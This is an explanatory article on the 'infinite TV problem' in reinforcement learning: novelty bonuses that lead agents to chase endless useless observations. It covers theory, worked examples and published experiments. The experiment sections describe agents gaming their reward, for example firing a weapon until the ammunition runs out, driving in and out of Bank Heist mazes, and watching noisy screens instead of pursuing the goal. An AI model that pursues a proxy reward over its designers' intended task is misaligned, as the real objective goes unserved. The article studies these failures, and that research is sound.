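# The infinite TV problem: when a reward for novelty leads a learning agent to endless useless states

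## Why learning agents are rewarded for novelty

The infinite TV problem is a failure in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Designers often add a second reward for reaching situations the program has not met before. The program can then get stuck forever on a source of endless new but useless situations. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) named the problem after an imagined television with infinitely many channels.

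### The learning loop

An agent is a program that learns by acting in an environment, such as a maze or a video game. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a new state and a reward follow. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, and training changes the policy so that the agent gets more reward. One run through the task, such as a single game, is an episode.

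The agent's observation is what it perceives, which is often only part of the state. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the screen shows how many keys the player holds but not which doors the player has opened. Many exploration methods treat observations as if they were states.

Training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones given less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

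The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and for almost nothing if it is 1,000 steps away. With γ = 0.999, the same two rewards count for 0.90 and 0.37. Small repeated rewards can add up. An agent that collects 0.02 at every step forever has a return of 0.02/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.99, that return is 2, which is more than a single immediate reward of 1.

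The true reward is the reward for the task, which the designer wants the agent to maximise. An intrinsic reward, or bonus, is any reward the designer adds to make the agent explore. The agent usually trains on a weighted sum of the two, but the designer judges it on the true reward alone.

### Rewards that random action does not find

An agent can only learn from rewards that it has received at least once. It therefore starts training by acting more or less at random, and many algorithms keep some randomness throughout. The simplest method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) observe in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that this works when rewards are dense, meaning that nearly every action brings some feedback, but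 works badly when rewards are sparse and only a long sequence of specific actions earns any.

If a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row, with four actions available each time, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in 4²⁰ (roughly a trillion) attempts. Exploring open space at random is easier but still slow, because the steps largely undo each other. An agent that steps left or right at random along a corridor needs about 10,000 steps on average to get 100 steps from where it began.

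Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for this difficulty. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and the score rises only when the player picks up an object or opens a door. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random needs hundreds of thousands of steps to pick up the first room's key, and millions to leave that room. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports a starker result from a nine-room maze, where agents started as far as possible from a goal that carried the only reward. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while those with an added bonus for surprising events typically learned to reach it every time.

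Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019), in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain*, give the example of a monkey searching a dense tree for a few hidden fruits. If the monkey picks branches at random, it keeps returning to branches without fruit. It does better by trying branches unlike those it has already tried, and it will do this if novelty is itself rewarding.

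Another reason for a novelty bonus is that many standard algorithms undervalue gathering information. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed with a sure supply of food. A nearby bush has a one-in-ten chance of being a better source, but crossing to it uses energy. A sensible estimate of the trip's value includes the option of coming back if the bush is bare. The algorithms leave that option out because they compare fixed policies under current beliefs and ignore that the policy will change once the caterpillar has seen the bush. A bonus for new experience can make up for the missing value.

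### A bonus from confidence intervals

The classic form of the bonus comes from statistics. Suppose an agent has tried an action in some state N times and averaged the rewards, each between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, places the true mean within 1.36/√N of that average with 95% confidence. The margin is 0.68 after four tries, 0.14 after a hundred and 0.014 after ten thousand. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the agent's uncertainty about where an action leads shrinks at the same rate. This makes 1/√N the central quantity in most theoretical work on exploration.

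The agent can use the margin by adding it to the estimate and then acting on the total. If a rarely tried action is in fact good, the agent finds this out and keeps it. If the action is poor, each further try narrows the margin until the total falls below that of some better action. Strehl and Littman applied this principle to whole environments in 2008, with an algorithm that computes the value of a state x as

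V(x) = maxₐ [ R̂(x,a) + γ·E[V(x′)] + β/√N(x,a) ].

Here R̂ is the average reward so far for action a, E[V(x′)] is the expected value of the next state, and β sets the size of the bonus. The value of the next state includes its own bonus, so a rarely visited state also raises the value of the states that lead to it. This lets the agent plan a route to states it has rarely visited. In effect, β/√N rewards the agent for going where its estimates are poor, and the visit improves them.

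The square root matters because the agent stops exploring too soon if the bonus shrinks as fast as 1/N. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng (2009) that no such bonus can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. With a 1/√N bonus, theorists can bound how far the agent falls short of the best policy after a finite time.

Such guarantees assume that the environment has a limited number of states and that each is worth checking. If an agent spreads a million steps evenly over 1,000 states, it visits each state 1,000 times, and the bonus falls to about 3% of its value on the first visit. From then on, the true reward determines what the agent does. Some of the visits will have gone to useless states, but that waste ends because the number of states is limited. The bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state, not on whether the visits were useful, so the designer has to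 assume that an unfamiliar state might lead to reward.

### Counting images that never repeat

Exact counts work in a small maze, where the agent can list every square, but they fail on images. If an enemy in a video game stands one pixel further to the left, the screen is a different image with its own count, which is almost always zero. Almost every image then earns the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't help the agent choose where to explore. A usable measure of novelty has to generalise, so that it treats an image as familiar when the agent has seen many similar ones.

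The solution of Bellemare and colleagues was the pseudo-count. They start from a density model, which assigns a probability to each image on the basis of all the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of image x before the model has trained on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ earlier sightings of x among n̂ images in total, then ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving these two equations for N̂ gives

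N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose a frame has never occurred before but resembles many others. The model gives it a probability of 0.010, which rises to 0.012 after one update on that frame. Its pseudo-count is 0.010 × 0.988/0.002, or about 4.9, although its real count is zero. If the probability of a frame from a new room rises by the same amount, from 0.0001 to 0.0021, its pseudo-count is only 0.05. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count and the 0.01 prevents division by zero. The bonus is 0.022 for the familiar-looking frame and 0.20 for the new room, about nine times as much.

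The researchers first tested the idea on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero the first time, then grew roughly in proportion to the real count while staying well below it. It also rose slightly while the chicken waited at the start, because the two scenes share much of the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had average scores close to zero, an agent with the bonus learned within 50 million frames to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms.

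The same paper connects novelty with learning through information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts a model's beliefs. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for their kind of density model, information gain never exceeds 1/√N̂. A bonus of that form should therefore drive at least as much exploration as one that rewards information gain directly. However, this information is about which images tend to appear, so an agent could gather plenty of it without learning how the game works.

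In 2017, *#Exploration*, by Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, introduced a simpler substitute that sorts images into bins and counts the visits to each bin. The basic method multiplies the image, as a list of numbers, by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the k results. Similar images tend to share the same string of signs, called a hash code. The bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits to the code. A larger k distinguishes images more finely, and k = 16 gives 65,536 possible codes. Raw pixels are a poor guide to which scenes are alike, so Tang and colleagues also trained a network to compress images into more meaningful codes. On four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, the agent with hash counts reached the goal in every task, while the same algorithm with only random noise in its actions failed in all four.

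Both methods lose part of the older theory. Strehl and Littman's algorithm can plan how to reach a state it has hardly visited, but Tang and colleagues note that their agent must find a new state by chance before it can receive a bonus for it.

### Prediction error, the noisy TV and random network distillation

Another family of methods rewards surprise. A network predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the agent receives the size of the error as a prediction-error bonus. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues used the squared error ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖², where f is the predicting network and φ turns an image into a shorter list of features. Errors are high where the agent has spent little time and fall as the network trains, so the bonus is a rough measure of unfamiliarity.

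A reward for prediction error fails when the environment is random. If a fair coin is scored as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the network has trained on. The usual illustration is the noisy TV, a source of random observations such as a screen of static or a set that changes channel at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching it because the bonus never runs out, even though the agent gains nothing it could use later.

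Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation (RND) to keep the convenience of prediction error without this defect. They list four causes of error: too few similar examples, randomness in what the network has to predict, a network that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only a shortage of examples indicates novelty. RND therefore replaces the task of predicting the future with an artificial one. A target network f receives random weights that never change. A second network f̂ trains to copy the target's output on the observations that the agent meets, and the bonus is the remaining error,

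‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target network always gives the same output for the same image, and the designer can make the copying network large enough to match it, which removes randomness and lack of capacity as causes of prediction error. If a television flips at random among thirty pictures, nobody can predict the next picture, but the copying network soon learns the target's output for all thirty and the bonus fades.

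If the second network learned to copy the target perfectly on every possible input, nothing would look new, but a test by Burda and colleagues suggests that ordinary training does not generalise that far. They trained the second network on images of handwritten digits, using many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen examples of that other digit was high when it had trained on few of them and fell as their number grew.

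They then compared RND with a prediction-error bonus and with no bonus on six Atari games with sparse rewards. Most of their runs lasted nearly two billion frames. These were the average final scores:

| Game | No bonus | Prediction-error bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
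| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others, so a reward for novelty does not solve the problem of sparse rewards in general. The prediction-error agent's collapse in Montezuma's Revenge does support the diagnosis. The experimenters had made the game's controls slightly unreliable, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where it was impossible to predict whether the next step would take it across the boundary.

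### The bonuses that researchers compare now

Pseudo-counts, hash codes and RND date from 2016 to 2018. Newer methods have followed, but RND is still a common reference point. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) keeps RND's pair of networks but draws the target network's output from a normal distribution, aiming to make the bonus more consistent. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which the authors concede may not hold for similar states.

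*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compares a new method with six others, which give a fair picture of the field, though they are not a survey of what practitioners use. The six include RND, a prediction-error bonus from 2017, and a bonus for disagreement among several predicting networks. A method from 2022 subtracts the model's estimate of the noise from its prediction error. The two most recent, EME (2024) and EDT (2025), are episodic bonuses, which reward states that are new within the current episode. EDT's bonus is the distance between the new state and the closest state in a memory of earlier ones. Hou and colleagues' own method rewards learning progress, the improvement of the agent's predictions over time, but they still describe robust exploration in the presence of noisy TVs as an open problem.

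## A television with infinitely many channels

### Where the phrase comes from

Lidayan and colleagues use the phrase in an appendix on common types of bonus and when each one helps. They warn that count-based bonuses, in which they include RND, can do harm when novelty is a poor guide to what is worth exploring. Their example is an "infinite TV problem", in which a television has infinitely many unique channels that all provide useless information. An earlier version of the paper used the same example in a passage on prediction-error bonuses, as a case in which RND would fail.

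RND copes with a television that flips at random among a few pictures. In a second appendix, Lidayan and colleagues point out that RND could still trap an agent forever in front of a television that shows an endless series of new images. These images could appear in a fixed order, so the television need not be random. The infinite TV is a thought experiment, and the paper's own experiments use a noisy television.

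The phrase does not seem to have spread. For example, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up Lidayan and colleagues' theory of how to design bonuses but does not use the phrase. The idea is older than the name. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), a simulated agent carries a television that it can watch at any time. Each time it watches, it sees a new image of white noise, so "the number of TV channels can be considered infinity".

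### How quickly the bonus fades

Suppose that a television has K channels and that the agent watches them in turn for T steps. It sees each channel T/K times. If it earns β/√N on the Nth view of a channel, then m views of that channel earn

β(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√m),

which is close to 2β√m when m is large. Setting m = T/K and multiplying by the number of channels gives a total bonus of about

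2β√(KT).

The total bonus keeps growing, but the agent has to watch four times as long to double it. The average bonus per step is 2β√(K/T), which shrinks towards zero.

With unlimited channels, every view is a first view. The bonus stays at β and the total is βT. These are the totals for β = 0.05, using the exact sums:

| Steps watched | 1 channel | 100 channels | Unlimited channels |
|---|---|---|---|
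| 100 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 93 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 993 | 50,000 |

The fading does not depend on the exact formula for the bonus. *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020) measures novelty as the average distance between a state and the k most similar states in memory, and proves that this score falls to zero when the number of states is finite. The agent eventually visits every state more than k times, so the nearest states in memory are copies of the current one. The proof does not apply to an infinite television, because the agent never sees the same channel twice.

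A real screen can show only a finite number of images, but usually far more than an agent could ever see. Even a grid of 8 by 8 squares, each black or white, has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. An agent that watched a million patterns a second would need more than 500,000 years to see them all.

With an episodic bonus, such as the count-based ones that Hou and colleagues describe, a television needs far fewer channels to keep rewarding the agent, because the counts restart with each episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a television with 1,000 channels can show a state that is new to that episode at every step, just as an infinite one could.

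### Watching television or walking to the goal

In an invented example, an agent with γ = 0.99 and β = 0.05 stands in front of an infinite television, twenty steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a true reward of 1 and ends the episode. Watching forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, while walking to the goal is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the agent keeps watching. It would do so even if all twenty squares on the way were new, because their novelty bonuses would add only about 0.9 to the value of the walk.

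Suppose the television has 100 channels. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the agent treats the current bonus as permanent when it compares its options. It then leaves the television when the bonus falls below 0.0082, since 0.0082/0.01 = 0.82. That happens after about 37 views of each channel, or 3,700 steps. An agent that foresaw the decline would leave only slightly earlier, because each channel's count rises by just one every 100 steps. With unlimited channels, the bonus is permanent, so the assumption makes no difference.

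The delay is proportional to the number of channels, so by the same calculation, 54 million channels would delay the agent by about two billion steps.

The designer could avoid the trap by setting β below 0.0082. However, the threshold depends on the size and distance of the true reward, which the designer often doesn't know. If the goal were 200 steps away, β would have to be below about 0.0013. A bonus that small would also encourage less exploration elsewhere. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because with γ = 0.999 the goal is worth 0.98 and the television is worth 50.

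The trap is weaker if the agent can collect the true reward repeatedly. Collecting the reward of 1 every twenty steps without ending the episode would be worth about 4.5, only a little less than watching the television.

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows about the goal. An agent that has not yet found it must choose between the television and the unexplored parts of the maze, which also contain new states. Suppose the nearest unexplored square is ten steps away, and the agent has visited each square on the route 25 times. The bonus is 0.01 per step on the way there and 0.05 per step in front of the television. Unexplored squares also give no more than 0.05 per step, so the agent earns more by staying at the television, however large the unexplored area is.

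Rewarding only increases in novelty may not remove the trap. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) describes a method called NovelD, which rewards the agent for moving from a less novel state to a more novel one. Switching from one new channel to another doesn't increase novelty, so it earns nothing. But NovelD doesn't penalize decreases, so an agent could alternate between looking at a familiar wall and looking at a new channel. If the wall's novelty is close to zero and each new channel's is 0.05, the agent earns about 0.05 on every second step. Those rewards are worth about 2.5, three times as much as the goal in the example.

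### Noise, unrelated pictures and useless lessons

Other bonuses can also fail with this television, depending on what the channels show. They might show noise, where every image is random, like static. They might show unrelated pictures, where each channel has its own fixed picture and seeing one doesn't help the agent predict another. Or they might show useless lessons, such as the rules of one invented card game after another, which the agent can learn but which don't help with its task. The table shows which bonuses can keep an agent watching indefinitely, assuming the agent can tell the channels apart.

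| Bonus | Noise | Unrelated pictures | Useless lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction-error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning-progress | No, once the model has learned the average image | Depends on how the designer measures progress | Yes |
| Information-gain | No, once the model knows how the noise behaves | Depends on what the model treats as unknown | Yes |

A count-based bonus depends only on the number of visits, so any supply of distinct images will do.

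An agent earns a prediction-error bonus only from images it cannot predict, such as static or unrelated pictures. With the card games, the error falls as the agent learns each game and rises again at the next channel. If a television displayed the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the prediction-error bonus would disappear once the network had learned to count, because it could then predict every image. The count-based bonus would remain, because each number would still be a new observation, though not a surprising one.

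According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the earliest proposed remedy for the noisy TV was to reward learning progress, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions. This remedy relies on a distinction that the paper also uses, between epistemic uncertainty, which more experience can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and remains. Static has plenty of aleatoric uncertainty, but the agent soon has nothing more to learn from it.

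Whether unrelated pictures allow learning progress depends on how the designer measures it. Memorising the picture on channel 7 does not help the agent predict the one on channel 8, so the agent makes no progress if the designer measures it on images still to come. But each new picture can count as progress if the designer measures how much better the model predicts a picture after training on it. The card games allow progress by either measure, and the agent never runs out of new ones.

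Information gain depends on what the agent's model treats as unknown. If the model treats the picture on each channel as a fixed but unknown property of the environment, the agent learns something from every new channel, and there are always more channels to view. If the model instead treats the pictures as random draws from a known distribution, viewing another channel yields no information gain.

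Learning progress and information gain are therefore not interchangeable. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) examines several rewards based on prediction errors, including a form of learning progress, as substitutes for information gain. It proves that none of them can determine the information gain in every environment from a finite number of steps.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a bonus that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty and fades to zero once the agent has learned how its surroundings behave. This keeps the agent from getting stuck on static, but it would not help with endless card games, because the agent would always have another game to learn.

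### An agent with a remote control

One way to make an agent ignore a television is to reward it only for surprises in things it can affect. The curiosity method that Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017 does this with a second network, which is given compressed versions of the observations before and after an action and is trained to predict which action the agent took. The compression only has to keep details that help with this prediction. If a television changes channel by itself, the picture doesn't help predict the agent's action, so the compression can drop it.

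This protection weakens when the agent holds the remote control. A change of picture is now evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the compression has to keep at least some information about the screen. If it keeps enough, each new channel can again produce a prediction error. Lidayan and colleagues describe the noisy TV as a screen that jumps to a random image whenever the agent takes a particular action. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) likewise describes it as a source of intrinsic reward that the agent controls and that does not help with the task.

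Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse a simple machine that separates control from learning. The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent first chooses permanently between two modes. Inspect mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the display off. Play mode leaves open whether the alarm will ring, but turns on the display, where the agent's buttons set a digit and a fair coin toss sets the colour. The agent knows these rules from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

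Several bonuses nevertheless lead the agent to choose play. The researchers prove that an agent maximising a reward for surprising observations will choose play for every discount factor between 0 and 1, because the coin toss stays unpredictable and keeps producing reward. An agent that maximises empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what it observes, also chooses play, because the buttons affect the display only in that mode. With a count-based bonus, the agent chooses play whenever the bonus is totalled over at least 64 steps. But the machine, like a television with very few channels, has only four distinct observations, so the average count-based bonus per step eventually falls to zero in either mode.

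Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by whether experience from one way of acting could substitute for experience from another. An agent that chose inspection can imitate the display by tossing its own coins, but an agent that chose play cannot reliably reproduce the answer about the alarm, because a long silence might mean that the alarm will ring later or never. By this standard, inspection is strictly better. However, the standard does not refer to any task, so an agent would also earn credit for learning the rules of useless card games.

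### When many channels count as one

The number of channels an agent can tell apart depends on how it represents what it sees. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) describes this representation with a function ψ, which turns each state into a set of features before the algorithm measures novelty. If ψ turned every picture into the single description "television on", the agent would treat all the channels as one, and the bonus would fade as it does for any other familiar state.

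Hash codes fall between these extremes. With 16-bit codes, an infinite television has at most 65,536 distinguishable channels. If the pictures spread evenly over the codes, the agent in the earlier example would leave after about 2.4 million steps. With 32-bit codes, it would leave after about 160 billion. An agent with the same learning algorithm may therefore leave an infinite television quickly or never, depending on how finely the designer divides up the images.

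RND has no explicit bins, so its behaviour depends on how well the copying network generalises. If training on some static images teaches the network to copy the target on other static images, the agent soon stops treating unseen static as new. In practice this generalisation can be incomplete, as in *Beyond Surprise*, where the RND agent still earned intrinsic reward from white noise.

If images are grouped so coarsely that a useful state has the same features as many useless ones, the bonus for the whole group may run out before the agent finds the useful state. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses* describes this risk for bonuses that count visits across all of training. If one channel showed a map of the maze, an agent that recorded only "television on" would get no extra bonus for finding it. To choose the right features, the designer needs some idea in advance of which differences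 matter for the task.

### The value of information and the value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues explain these failures by looking at what an agent's experience is worth in true reward. They describe the agent's situation by its physical state s and its history h, which contains everything it has observed so far. Let V(s, h) be the expected true return in that situation for an ideal agent, one that plans ahead and allows for what it will learn later. Let h₀ be the starting history, when the agent has only its initial beliefs.

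The value of opportunity is

V_O = V(s, h₀).

This is the value the physical state would have if the agent had learned nothing. It is higher near a known reward and lower near a dangerous cliff.

The value of information is

V_I = V(s, h) − V(s, h₀).

This is the extra return the agent can expect from the same physical state because of what it has learned. The two values add up to V(s, h), the total value of the agent's situation.

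Another invented example puts numbers on them. An agent stands at a junction between two corridors, with a television beside it. A reward of 1 lies at the end of one corridor, 20 steps away, and each corridor is equally likely to be the right one. With no further information, the agent picks a corridor. Half the time it reaches the reward after 20 steps. Otherwise it has to walk back and try the other corridor, which takes 60 steps in all. With γ = 0.99, its expected return is

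½ × 0.99²⁰ + ½ × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.68.

This is the value of opportunity at the junction. If the agent had seen a map, it could go straight to the reward and expect 0.82. The map's value of information is therefore about 0.14.

Suppose the agent watches a thousand useless channels instead. Its history is longer, but it still has no reason to prefer one corridor. The best plan and the expected return are the same as before, so V_I is zero. The agent has not moved, so V_O is still 0.68. Counting the current channel as part of the physical state makes no difference, because the corridors are the same whatever is on the screen. This holds whether the channels show card games, unrelated pictures or static. The agent may learn a great deal from the card games, but none of it helps to find the reward.

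Watching also delays the reward. If the agent watches for 100 steps before leaving, the value of its plan, measured from the start, drops from 0.68 to 0.25. Over those steps, it collects 5 in novelty bonuses when β = 0.05.

A novelty bonus is meant to approximate the value of information. This is often reasonable in a maze. As Lidayan and colleagues note, even finding that a section contains no reward is valuable, because the agent can then search a smaller area. But each new channel on the infinite television earns the same bonus as a new part of the maze, even though watching it doesn't help the agent find the reward.

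Whether watching is worthwhile also depends on what the agent expects to find. Suppose some of the channels, scattered at random, show the map. One more step of watching loses about 1% of 0.68, or 0.007, to delay, while finding the map adds 0.14. An ideal agent should keep watching if more than about one channel in twenty shows the map, and start walking if the share is smaller. The count-based bonus is 0.05 per new channel whatever that share is.

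An endless supply of new knowledge can also be worth pursuing. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes an environment in which rewards have no upper limit and the agent can always learn something that lets it earn them faster. The best agent in this environment never completely stops exploring. A rule that made every agent stop exploring after a fixed time would free agents from the infinite television, but it would reduce the true reward they could earn here.

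## Maze agents in front of a screen

Several research groups have put a television in a maze or game that an agent has to explore. Most of these televisions show random images, so the experiments test the noisy TV problem. Some rarely show the same image twice, so those experiments also test novelty bonuses.

### Agents that stop exploring

In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues tested the noisy-TV thought experiment by adding a television to their nine-room maze, where the only reward is at the far end. They also gave the agent an action that changes the channel at random. They tried two prediction-error bonuses. One measured errors in predicting features from a network with fixed random weights. The other used the features that Pathak and colleagues' method learns, which mostly describe things the agent can affect. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents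 still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

The main text doesn't give the number of channels, but a few would be enough to trap the agent, because it can't predict which picture a random change will bring, however familiar the pictures are.

Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not seen this effect in ordinary games. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, came across it in a maze without one. The standard actions in their simulator include firing a weapon. An agent with Pathak and colleagues' bonus learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition, because it could not predict how the shots would change the picture.

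The researchers then removed the true reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. The agent with the curiosity bonus scored 72, while the same algorithm with no reward at all scored 191. Removing the firing action raised the curious agent's score only to 87. The agent now tended to get stuck close to walls with varied textures, probably because a small movement there changes the whole view.

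Bank Heist, an Atari game in which a getaway car drives through mazes to reach banks, also has an unintended source of endless novelty. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, noticed that an agent with Pathak and colleagues' bonus drove in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less of the maze, so the score alone was a misleading measure of how well it explored.

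### Rewarding only distant places

An agent can change the channel in one step, however strange the new picture is. Savinov and colleagues therefore give a bonus for an observation only if the agent would need many steps to reach it from the observations already in its memory.

To estimate the number of steps, the researchers first let an agent act at random and record what it sees. They label two observations as near if at most five steps separate them, and as far if the gap is much larger. A network trained on these pairs learns to tell near from far with about 93% accuracy. Its output is close to 1 for near pairs and close to 0 for far ones.

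During an episode, the agent keeps a memory of up to 200 earlier observations. At each step, the network compares the current observation with everything in the memory. Let C be the 90th percentile of the results. (The maximum would be the natural choice, but then a single mistaken comparison could make a new place look familiar.) The bonus is

b = α(0.5 − C),

where α sets its size. If C is 0.1, the agent earns 0.4α and the observation goes into the memory. If C is 0.9, the agent loses 0.4α and the memory stays as it is. The memory starts empty in each episode.

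Savinov and colleagues tested this in randomly generated mazes. The agent had two minutes of game time and earned 10 points each time it reached a goal. A television filled the lower right quarter of its view. In one version, a special action switched the screen to a random animal photograph from a set of 3, 10 or 30. In another, the screen showed random static, with an effectively infinite number of patterns, which changed either at every step or only when the agent used the special action.

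These are the average scores over 30 runs in the harder mazes, where the agent never started in the same room as the goal:

| Bonus | No TV | 3 photos | 10 photos | 30 photos | Static on request | Constant static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Pathak and colleagues' method | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Distance, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 11.3 | 13.4 |
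| Distance, network trained alongside the agent | 40.5 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 12.5 | 26.0 |
| New squares on the map | 54.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 35.5 |

The last row is a reference method that uses the agent's true position, so nothing on the screen can affect its bonus. Its score still fell by about a third when the television was there, so something other than the bonus must cause part of the drop, most likely the useless picture covering a quarter of the view. But Pathak and colleagues' bonus was better than no bonus when there was no television, and worse than no bonus in every version with one, which suggests a trap.

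The distance bonus became less effective as the number of photographs grew. With the network trained beforehand, the score fell from 13.8 with three photographs to 7.4 with thirty, barely above the 6.3 scored without a bonus. In the easier mazes it fell from 19.8 to 13.1. The reference method's score hardly changed as photographs were added, so they seem to have weakened the distance bonus itself.

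The decline did not continue when static on request gave the same agent an unlimited number of images. It scored 11.3 in the harder mazes and 14.8 in the easier ones, both higher than with thirty photographs. The number of images may matter less than how different they look to the network, and patterns of static may look more alike than photographs of different animals. The version with a network trained alongside the agent had less regular scores. In the easier mazes it scored 24.3 with 3 photographs, 26.6 with 10 and 18.5 with 30.

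The remedy also depends on a network that estimates distances accurately. When the researchers used one trained in a very different environment, a single room instead of a maze, the agent's coverage score was 43, compared with 191 when it received no bonus.

### Screens that defeat random network distillation

RND can get used to a television with a few pictures, so researchers had usually assumed that random events could not trap it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a simple simulator of rooms on a grid. They made one action, "done", do nothing except replace about half of the next observation with random numbers. These observations almost never repeat, so the television has an effectively infinite number of pictures. They counted how many different states each agent visited in layouts of four and six rooms. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric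 Uncertainty Estimation*, the later version of the study, reports that the television trapped RND but not an agent given a bonus for disagreement among several predicting networks.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues repeated the test in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the game's picture with images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. The agents trained on the bonus alone, and the researchers used the game's reward only to measure progress. RND did well without the television and badly with it. They conclude that RND remains vulnerable when the trap contains many novel states. The set of photographs is finite, but the copying network has to train on a great many of them before the bonus fades, which may take up much of the agent's training.

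The television in *Beyond Surprise* shows new white noise at every viewing, which makes it the closest to an infinite TV. The agent searches a randomly laid-out 3D maze for a red box and gets a reward of 1 for finding it. The researchers trained each agent for four million steps and averaged the results of five runs.

An agent with no bonus reached an average return of about 0.85. Agents with RND or a bonus for disagreement among predicting networks did worse. Only the agent that combined RND with the researchers' own remedy, a memory for surprises, did better than the agent with no bonus. It reached about 0.9, around 25% better than RND alone. But this was only 0.05 above the agent with no bonus, which had already solved most of the task. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the memory offsets the harm from RND than that it helps an agent find rewards it would otherwise miss.

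The researchers also tried a count-based version, which used hash codes to count similar errors from RND. Even with 128-bit codes, its best configuration, it did much worse than the version with a memory. They suggest that it always gave high bonuses for white noise. A count-based bonus should fail this way on an infinite television, although this version counted errors rather than the images themselves.

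### Subtracting noise and recognising familiar surprises

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' remedy keeps the prediction-error bonus but subtracts the part of the error that the agent should expect. Their network has two outputs. One is a prediction x̂ of the next observation, and the other is an estimate σ̂² of how much the observation will vary around that prediction. The bonus is

‖x − x̂‖² − ησ̂²,

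where σ̂² is added up over all the parts of the observation and η is usually 1. For a fair coin, where the squared error is always 0.25, the bonus reaches zero once the network also estimates the variance as 0.25.

The network has to learn the variance from its own errors. If e is the squared error, training minimises

e/σ̂² + λ log σ̂².

The first term is large if the network estimates too little variance, and the second is large if it estimates too much. With λ = 1, the sum is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. With λ = 0.1, it is lowest at ten times that value. The researchers used 0.1 in MiniGrid because the network otherwise tended not to predict any variance there. They also set negative bonuses to zero, in case the variance estimates were too high.

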